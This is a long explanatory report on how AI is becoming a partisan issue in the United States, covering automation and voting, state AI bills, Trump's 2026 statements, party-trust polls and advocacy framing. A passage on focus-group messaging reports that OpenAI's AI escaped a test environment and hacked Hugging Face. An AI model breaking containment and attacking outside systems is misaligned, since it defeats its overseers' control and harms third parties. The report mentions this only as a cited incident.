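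Very few studies have looked directly at votes. The belief groups in the North American survey did predict vote choice, according to Magistro, but people's existing party loyalties could explain both their votes and their beliefs. A 2024 study by Borwein and others, as summarized by Battiston and colleagues, found that offshoring (moving jobs abroad) drove support for candidates who promise to protect workers in a way that automation and AI did not.

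Industrial robots provide the best evidence that automation can affect real elections. According to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018), *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that Donald Trump gained more support in the 2016 US presidential election where exposure to robots was higher, after accounting for offshoring and trade. The researchers also estimated that if robot use had not grown in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and their 46 electoral votes would have given her the presidency by 278 to 260.

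That estimate makes the effect of robots sound larger than it was. Clinton lost each of the three states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the result. Frey and colleagues advised caution. Voters in places with many robots may also differ from other voters in ways the study could not fully measure.

The pattern also appears in western Europe, where Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found that exposure to automation increased support for the radical right, as PsyPost reports. Exposed workers also felt worse off, were less likely to have a permanent contract, and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy.

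These workers moved right even though left-wing parties usually offer more generous benefits to people who lose their jobs. One explanation, for which Haslberger and colleagues point to work by Nicole Wu and others, is that people blame trade and immigration for harm that technology has caused. A factory may install robots in the same years that it moves some work to Mexico, and a worker who loses a job there can't easily tell which change was responsible. Some politicians are also eager to blame foreign competition, which is already a familiar explanation. Wu titled a 2023 article "Restrict foreigners, not robots", and the Substituters' support for immigration restrictions fits this account.

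Zhang also found that learning about the threat from automation did not make participants less opposed to trade or immigration, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). This suggests that their opposition did not come simply from a lack of information. It may have had other causes, such as a dislike of cultural change. It may also have started with a lost job and then become part of their politics, in which case a few facts would no longer change it.

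Other explanations don't assume that anyone is mistaken. A worker who feels that the government has failed might vote for the party most hostile to it. Someone who lost a respected skilled trade may resent the loss of status more than the loss of income, and a welfare payment would do little to restore that status. *Automation and political realignment* (2025) examines this kind of status anxiety in British survey data from 1991 to 2008.

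### Why office workers may react differently

Robots mostly replaced factory workers, but today's AI writes text and code and analyzes documents, tasks that college graduates tend to do. In the United States, college graduates now lean heavily Democratic. The workers most exposed to AI therefore start out with different politics from the factory workers whom robots displaced.

This shows up in who uses AI at work. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used it frequently in the first quarter of 2026. It would be easy to conclude that Democrats like AI more, but most of the difference comes from education. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in both parties, 40% of graduates and 18% of other workers use AI frequently. If 55% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans are graduates, then out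 of every 100 workers in each party:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates using AI frequently | 55 × 0.40 = 22.0 | 32 × 0.40 = 12.8 |
| Other workers using AI frequently | 45 × 0.18 = 8.1 | 68 × 0.18 = 12.2 |
| Total | 30.1 | 25.0 |

The example reproduces the real gap even though party makes no difference to how any graduate or non-graduate behaves.

In an earlier version of their paper, Bloom and Makridis used 34,749 survey responses from 2024 and 2025, in which 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were graduates. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI daily or a few times a week. The gap fell to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points after they accounted for education. After they also accounted for occupation, industry and personal characteristics, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely than Republicans to use AI. The study left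 out people who had only ever called themselves independents, so it provides little evidence about voters without a party.

Expectations about AI may be turning partisan, even though its use at work is not. Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans barely differed in how likely they thought they were to lose their jobs to technology. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had appeared, which Bloom and Makridis could not attribute to education or occupation. In a May 2026 Axios-Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, according to The Washington Times (2026).

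Where people work also affects which elections AI could influence. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) estimates how exposed each US county is, using data on what people do with the AI model Claude. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024. These include San Francisco and Manhattan, where anger over lost office jobs would be unlikely to win Republicans a presidential race but could affect a Democratic primary. Among the swing states, Arizona and Georgia are highly exposed, while Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, the states in the robot study's alternative election, are moderately exposed.

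It isn't clear how office workers exposed to AI would shift politically. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that in western Europe, workers in more exposed occupations are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right. Its explanation is that many of these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* finds instead that exposure is associated with more support for the radical right across 26 European countries.

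The two studies cover different countries, and the 26-country study measures exposure by comparing technology patents with the tasks in each occupation. Its surveys began in 2016, so they mostly describe workers who had never used a capable chatbot. Any effect in those years would have come from older forms of AI or from something else about the occupations.

Workers whose jobs are exposed to AI are not all threatened by it. A programmer and a translator may both have jobs that AI can partly do, but one might get a raise while the other loses most of their clients. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked people in Great Britain about risks and opportunities separately, because the two could affect their politics differently. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a four-country study, the workers who felt threatened by AI wanted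 more redistribution. This held both for those who value work for its own sake and for those who work mainly for the money, although the study shows only a correlation.

Professionals who are optimistic about AI could come to see it as a threat if employers began to replace them in large numbers. Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, raises the possibility that they would then turn to right-wing populists, as many less educated workers have. But graduates tend to be more liberal on immigration and other social questions, which would make such parties harder for them to support. They may also be less likely to blame foreigners for losing their jobs, because those who have used chatbots at work will probably know that AI replaced them.

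## How a new issue becomes partisan, and how far AI has gone

Office workers who lose their jobs to AI can punish one party for it only if the parties have taken different sides on AI. The parties had not yet done so when US states began to regulate AI in 2019. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies how state legislators dealt with AI from 2019 to 2022, when few of them had a party line to follow. Some AI bills passed unanimously and others split the parties, so the researchers could look for what made a bill partisan.

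### Four triggers

They describe four "partisan triggers", features of a debate that can send politicians back to their party's usual position. Take a bill about software that screens job applicants. Its sponsor needs a problem definition, an account of what is wrong, which might be secrecy or racial bias. The sponsor also needs a policy tool, such as a notice to applicants or a fine for employers. The third trigger is the stakeholders, the groups that lobby and testify. A bill that only civil rights groups support may put off Republicans, and one that only employers support may put off Democrats. The fourth is the policy subsystem, the settled circle of officials, groups and ideas around one policy area. As a labor bill, it would run into a long-standing argument between unions and employers.

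Sponsors can often choose the subsystem, because AI touches so many policy areas. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means pursuing a goal in whichever policy area it is most likely to succeed. It resembles "venue shopping", in which campaigners who expect to lose in a legislature try a court or an agency instead. But a subsystem shopper may stay in the same legislature and try to change what its members think the bill is about.

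The case studies cover these measures:

| Measure | Main problem in the debate | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, pretrial release software | Secrecy | Public access to documents and data | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Secrecy and privacy | Notice and consent | Bipartisan |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to that law | Racial bias | Reporting applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
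| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Racial bias | Self-testing and self-reporting | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including racial bias | Pause on purchases, interim rules | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill covered software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first warned of racial bias. One representative answered that there was no such bias, and a witness for the state's criminal defense lawyers called the bias theoretical, unlike the unfairness of cash bail. Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, then argued for transparency instead, since nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, kept the requirement for public access, and passed the bill unanimously.

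The bill also had an unusual ally in the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers. The group was central to drafting it, because software that gets more defendants released without bail takes business from those companies. Republican legislators tend to listen to industry, and here an established industry was asking for regulation. Testimony from an American Civil Liberties Union witness about a lawsuit over algorithms in Idaho's Medicaid decisions interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The debate moved away from criminal justice, where the parties have fixed positions, toward the government's own use of software, where they did not.

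In Illinois, the 2019 law required employers to tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment shifted the focus from secrecy to racial bias. Employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person now had to report the race and ethnicity of their applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

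The closest comparison is in Colorado, which passed both laws a year apart. In the 2021 debate over insurance pricing, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for big changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. It was a familiar fight between business and its critics, and the vote followed party lines. The 2022 law was tougher because it paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. But six academics spoke for it, only two witnesses spoke against it, and its sponsors had combined policing and education in one bill. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

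A strict rule therefore doesn't always cause a party fight. It is harder to tell why Colorado avoided one, because the two debates differed in problem, witnesses and subsystem. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only measures that passed, so their evidence would omit a bill that activated every trigger and died in committee.

In addition to the case studies, they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, about 2%. Of those who replied, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The parties differed more on how to respond, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. The parties also disagreed about uses of AI in policy areas that were already partisan. Among Democrats,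 51% thought the risks of police AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans, and for autonomous weapons the figures were 65% and 29%. The two parties gave almost the same answer about self-driving cars.

The large differences between the parties are more reliable than the apparent agreement. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of less than about 18 points could easily be due to chance, at least where opinion is evenly divided, and the survey could easily have missed a real disagreement of 10 points. The legislators who answered an email about AI may also care more about it than the 98% who didn't.

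Members of both parties can also support the same rules for different reasons. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some Republicans accepted mild rules because these gave AI tacit approval and headed off stricter ones, while some Democrats accepted them as a first step. They call this "pseudo-consensus". Such agreement can last until someone proposes stricter rules.

### How supporters follow their leaders

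Hardly any voters watch an insurance hearing in Colorado. They mostly learn about such disputes through party cues, if they learn about them at all. In *Issue Evolution* (1989), Carmines and Stimson describe how voters followed party leaders on race, with activists as the link between them. Activists noticed the division in Congress first, and ordinary supporters sorted themselves more slowly over the following years.

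Gabriel Lenz tested one step of this process in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people. One of his cases is the 2000 presidential election, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. During the campaign, people's opinions of the idea came to match their choice of candidate more closely. Voters could have switched to the candidate they agreed with, or kept their candidate and changed their opinion. By comparing their answers with earlier ones, Lenz found that voters mostly kept their candidate and tended to adopt that candidate's position once they learned it.

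On this account, an issue becomes partisan only if leaders take visibly different positions and their supporters notice. Experiments can create both conditions. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told some of them which party supported it. Among those who were told, liberals backed the strict plan if Democrats did, and conservatives backed the generous plan if Republicans did. They also denied that the endorsement had influenced them.

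People can divide over a new issue without any leader's help. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009), by Dan Kahan and colleagues, showed this in a study of more than 1,800 Americans. Most had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Those given no further information had similar views whatever their values. Others read the same short, balanced account of the possible risks and benefits, which mentioned no party, and their views split according to their values. Those who favored free markets and traditional authority became more likely to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while those with egalitarian and communal values became less likely to.

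Learning about AI may not be enough to polarize people. Kahan and colleagues found a division over nanotechnology that politicians could have used but didn't, and nanotechnology never became a partisan issue in the United States. Congress funded it with support from both parties, no president campaigned against it, and most people still didn't think about it.

In the late 1990s, nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the gap was more than 30 points. A common explanation is that conservative groups spread doubt about the science. But Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Democrats calling for action were more prominent in climate coverage than Republicans denying the problem. Their evidence suggests that Republican voters were partly reacting against these Democratic messages.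 If so, a party can polarize an issue by embracing it, and Democrats who campaign on AI safety could turn Republican voters against AI rules that those voters now support.

Voters may also overestimate how partisan everyone else is. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) found that most Republicans and most Democrats believed in climate change. Each side still preferred policies from its own party, and overestimated how much other people would do the same.

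The equivalent experiment for AI would describe one policy, such as safety testing before release, and randomly vary whether Democrats, Republicans or nobody endorsed it. Researchers seem to have published very few experiments of this kind.

The history of public opinion on AI suggests that cues could still push it in either direction. Jacobson and colleagues note that in Zhang and Dafoe's early survey, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, and party did not significantly predict whether people thought governing AI was important. Democrats are now the more worried party. That reversal would be hard to explain if people's values alone determined their views on AI.

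### The fight over state laws

National Republicans first divided publicly over preemption, federal action that overrides or blocks state AI laws. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a ten-year block on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican, stopped him. Smith reports that she argued states had to be able to protect children and Tennessee's "creators", its musicians and other artists, until Congress passed its own law. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

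Blackburn's argument is a good example of a changed subsystem. Preemption appealed to most Republican leaders when it was treated as a question about technology and growth, but it was much harder for a Republican to defend when the question was about children, artists and the rights of states.

After a second attempt in Congress also failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. It directed White House officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a critical report from the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The order also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money. But a president can't cancel a state law by order, so the framework still needed votes in Congress. According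 to Smith, Democrats mostly rejected federal safeguards they thought were weaker than existing state laws, and many preferred to wait until after the midterms.

This was a dispute about policy tools. The two sides disagreed about which government should write the rules and how strict they should be, and neither had to argue that AI was harmless.

### Trump's changing statements

On September 14, 2026, Trump turned the dispute over AI into one about whether its risks are real. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Trump replied in a series of posts that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", that limits on AI would please only China, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*,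 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

That comparison gave Republicans who already thought climate change was a hoax a ready-made opinion about AI. The emphasis on China worked similarly, though it was less hostile. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. People who share a fear of AI can still divide by party when the question is about national competition.

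The heads of several leading AI companies wanted more government oversight, and a Republican president refused it with support from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. This was unusual, because in most fights over regulation the industry resists and Republicans take its side. Elon Musk was one of those asking for oversight, and Republicans like him far more than the general public does. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) puts his net favorability, the favorable share minus the unfavorable, at +31 among Republicans and −20 among all Americans. But 65% of Americans did not know who Altman was and 83% did not know Amodei, so most voters could not have taken a cue from either.

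Trump's position then softened. On September 29, he announced that AI company leaders had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord still left control with the companies. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues a few years earlier, just 8% of Republican state legislators had preferred industry self-regulation, so Trump was leaving companies much more control than most of those legislators had wanted.

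In early November, Trump said in a television interview that the risks were manageable, which Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated as a change of tone. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) reported that he did not mind guardrails, provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, and was willing to work with Democrats on them. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reported. A loyal Republican could have taken three different positions from Trump in ten weeks, although all three included opposition to strict rules.

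Congressional Democrats have moved toward strict AI rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Backers | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
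| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Includes one Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

None of these bills had become law by December 4, 2026. The pattern of support is consistent with the parties disagreeing over which policy tools to use, since the power to block a product is one of the most formal kinds of regulation. But members of Congress often introduce bills with few cosponsors, so a short list of backers is poor evidence of how other members would vote. The SAFE AI Act also had a Republican backer, which shows that Republicans could still support strict regulation.

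### Which party voters trust

If voters had absorbed these signals, they should have some idea which party they trust on AI, but the polls seem to contradict one another. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September in which Republicans led by two points, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in that poll on which Republicans led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats, even though Rasmussen's polls have often been more favorable to Republicans than other firms' polls.

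Much of the disagreement comes from the answer options. In the April poll by Fox News (2026), nearly everyone chose one party or the other. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2025) and a December round of the same survey let people say that the parties were about the same or that they weren't sure. The last column of the table adds up everyone who chose a party.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic lead | Chose either party |
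|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2025 | 15% | 22% | −7 | 37% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | 18% | 20% | −2 | 38% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | +5 | 97% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | 40% | 42% | −2 | 82% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | +2 | 44% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 42% | 29% | +13 | 71% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | 32% | 23% | +9 | 55% |

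Neither party has a clear lead on AI in the AP-NORC poll or the New York Times/Siena poll, although 44% of respondents named a party in the first and 82% did in the second. Roughly half the people who named a party in the Times poll might not have done so if "neither" had been an option, as it was in AP-NORC's poll, where 39% chose it. Pew Research Center (2026) likewise found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

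Timing doesn't explain the Democratic leads very well. The Times published its poll the day after Trump's "hoax" posts, so it probably did most of its interviews before them. The polls that found a large Democratic lead came afterward, but so did AP-NORC's, which found a lead of only two points. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked about "Trump and Republicans" instead of the Republican Party, which may have lost Republicans some support from people who dislike Trump.

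Some of the Democratic lead on AI may reflect a general preference for the party. People who have decided to vote Democratic will often name the Democrats on any issue a pollster raises. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), voters preferred a Democratic House by 12 points and trusted Democrats on AI by 13. Democrats also led by 13 on the cost of living and by 24 on health care. The lead on AI is about what general preference would predict, while the lead on health care is twice that, which looks like issue ownership.

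Neither party owns the issue yet, and even party supporters are unusually hesitant to trust their own side on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and about three in ten in each party trusted neither, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Navigator Research found that 44% of Americans were unsure or trusted neither party on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

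### How far polarization has gone

By the end of 2026, national politicians had recognizable left and right positions on AI, mainly over how much power government should have over AI companies. Trump wanted companies to police themselves, and leading Democrats wanted a regulator that could block their products. But the dispute was still largely between Trump and Democrats, because other Republicans had taken a range of positions. Rothschild describes Democrats, too, as "all over the map" on what to do. The Senate vote on state laws was lopsided, which would be very surprising on an issue as partisan as abortion.

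Voters had moved much less. The best evidence comes from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, just after the "hoax" posts. The same respondents answered questions about Trump, his AI policy and AI itself.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 73 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
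| Put safety before innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 |

The gap is smaller on questions less directly about Trump. Nearly three-quarters of Republicans put safety first a day or two after Trump had called the danger a hoax. Forty-two percent of Republicans were unsure what they thought of his AI policy, although almost none were unsure about his presidency overall. Many also hadn't noticed his position, so an immediate shift in their opinion would have been surprising. Forty-two percent thought that he put innovation first, 28% thought that he put safety first, and the rest did not know.

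Later polls suggest a shift. Navigator Research found that Republicans' net favorability toward AI rose from −1 in September to +15 in early October. Republicans may have been responding to Trump, or they may have been returning to their earlier view after a few weeks of alarming news, since they had been at +17 the previous December and favorability among all Americans also rose by 10 points over the same month. The 22-point gap between the parties' supporters in AP-NORC's poll on whether AI is developing too fast is stronger evidence that they are diverging, though 54% of Republicans shared the majority view.

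Trump may not be the only cause of that separation. Axios (2026) suggested in May that Trump's embrace of AI was reassuring some Republicans, but also that young people, who lean Democratic, were becoming anxious about entry-level jobs. The gap between the parties could therefore come from a generational one. Panel surveys like Lenz's could separate these explanations by showing whether individual Republicans changed their minds after learning Trump's position.

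A vote in Congress on one of the federal bills would probably polarize voters more than Trump's posts have. Every member would have to take a recorded position, which candidates could repeat in advertisements until their supporters knew it. If most Republicans voted no and most Democrats voted yes, voters would have the clear, lasting cue they have so far lacked. Supporters would have little reason to treat AI regulation as a test of party loyalty if both parties split.

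## How advocacy groups shape what the public hears

Voters who get no clear cue on AI from their party still hear a lot about it, much of it from groups campaigning for or against government action. Five kinds of groups do most of this campaigning in the United States.

| Group | Central claim | Main audience | Typical messengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and investors who want fast development | Heavy regulation would slow growth and give China the lead | Federal officials, especially Republicans | Investors and executives |
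| AI safety groups | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control | Policymakers and, increasingly, the general public | Scientists and former politicians |
| Groups focused on present harms | AI already discriminates against people and helps the powerful watch them | Legislators, courts and journalists | Civil rights lawyers and academics |
| Labor unions | Employers will use AI to cut jobs and pay | Workers and Democratic politicians | Union members, including famous actors |
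| Child-protection groups | Companies sell chatbots that endanger children | Parents in both parties | Bereaved parents |

The industry's best-known campaign group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. It campaigns against candidates who favor AI regulation. It has raised more than $100 million, according to Blavity, and its supporters include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI says it is not affiliated with the group and has given it no money, Obsolete reports.

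The AI company Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety candidates in both parties and had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes it for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs this way while demanding transparency from AI companies.

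According to Mickle's *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, some AI safety groups get money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. One of them, PauseAI, campaigns to halt AI development and has grown from five active local groups to 30. Its Boise group, started by a rock bassist and a music teacher, has ten volunteers and 500 signatures on a petition.

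Groups focused on present harms mostly rely on members' donations and foundation grants. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Unions rely on members' dues, and their most powerful tactic is the strike. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for almost four months in 2023, partly to make studios get performers' consent and pay them before using digital copies of them. Many child-protection groups are small charities that depend on donations. Their best-known campaign brought parents to a Senate hearing in September 2025 to describe how their teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots.

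All these groups try to change how people see AI. They can draw more attention to it, frame it as one kind of problem instead of another, or find a messenger their audience trusts.

### Getting people to care

At first, AI safety groups relied heavily on warnings of extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leading scientists and company heads signed it.

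Such warnings have attracted attention without mobilizing many people, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). Online searches for "AI extinction" remained very rare, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In the paper's test of messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to dangers they can imagine happening to them.

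That ranking is useful to campaigners, but the top message in such a test can still move hardly anyone to act. Search data have a similar limit, since they measure curiosity rather than action.

A pilot experiment by Noah Wilson, who advocates building a mass movement, seems much more encouraging for warnings of catastrophe, but it relied on participants to judge how their own views had changed. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% said they had become more concerned. They could have guessed that the researcher hoped for this answer.

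In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans the same kinds of questions before and after they read about AI. The 97 who read articles about the dangers of AI changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms such as "think" and some of which avoided them. This wording had little or no effect, so campaigners probably gain more from having something alarming to report than from using vivid language.

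These participants were paid to read the articles, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed a comprehension test. Voters can scroll past the same articles. The experiment therefore shows that a warning can persuade people who pay attention to it, but getting that attention is the harder task for a campaign.

### Framing the problem

Groups focused on AI's present harms have long complained that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. The magazine Noema argued in 2023 that this talk could draw regulators, researchers and the public away from problems like mass surveillance and disinformation.

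*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of this claim. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. In February, participants rated what AI was capable of causing. In May, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be. In June, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

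The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The last column adjusts for the 69 hypotheses the researchers had registered. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm on each, three or four would be expected to look real even if the headlines did nothing.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
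| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. The headlines lowered only one rating of immediate harm, and that drop did not recur in the larger June experiment, so there is little evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in June also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

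This is good evidence that a person can worry about both at once, but weaker evidence about institutions, whose time is limited. A Senate committee that spends an afternoon on rogue superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. A newspaper may also run a story about extinction instead of one about surveillance, and comparing readers of the first story with people who read nothing doesn't measure the effect of losing the second.

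Other tests compare the main frames in the American debate. Toscano and Stone showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works "against the working man" won 44% agreement. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI was a moral obligation, and 31% disagreed. Sam Altman's statement about scientific progress did better than Andreessen's, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. The statements differ in much more than their frame, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how well each frame works.

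Toscano and Stone also ran a randomized experiment in which voters learned one position of a Democratic or Republican candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harms to children helped candidates of both parties with their own voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about a candidate who wanted to limit state AI laws. These results rest on people's reports of how they would vote, which are unreliable.

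The industry's most effective argument seems to be competition with China. It raised support for moving fast in the America's New Majority Project poll, though not to a majority. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, also found that most preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Promises of a better future may be less effective. When the research firm Engagious tested an optimistic script on focus groups in the summer of 2026, participants did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, more food and a richer economy.

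### Finding a messenger

Few studies of AI have changed only the speaker while keeping the words the same, as Cohen did with parties and welfare proposals. The evidence about messengers is therefore less certain than the evidence about frames.

The most informative recent test is Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show their reaction to each part of a message. In late July, groups of conservatives and liberals heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

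For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's AI had escaped a test environment that July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded speculative in July, but it now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and did not randomly assign people to the two versions. The results therefore don't establish that citing an incident persuades conservatives better than citing an executive. Musk's failure to persuade them is still interesting because he was so popular with Republicans. Perhaps conservatives liked him but didn't believe a warning from someone who was selling the product.

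*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* used a panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. Views of AI scientists were less politicized, however. People in both parties may therefore listen to a researcher who warns about AI, but many will also see that researcher as partly responsible for the problem.

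### Humans First

Humans First tried to solve this problem by recruiting people whom conservatives already trusted. The idea came partly from Joe Allen, who covered technology for *War Room*, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon's podcast. Allen feared "transhumanism", the belief that technology can free people from human limits, and thought it should particularly worry Christians. He doubted AI would lead to collective ruin but thought warning of it could support a social movement, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*.

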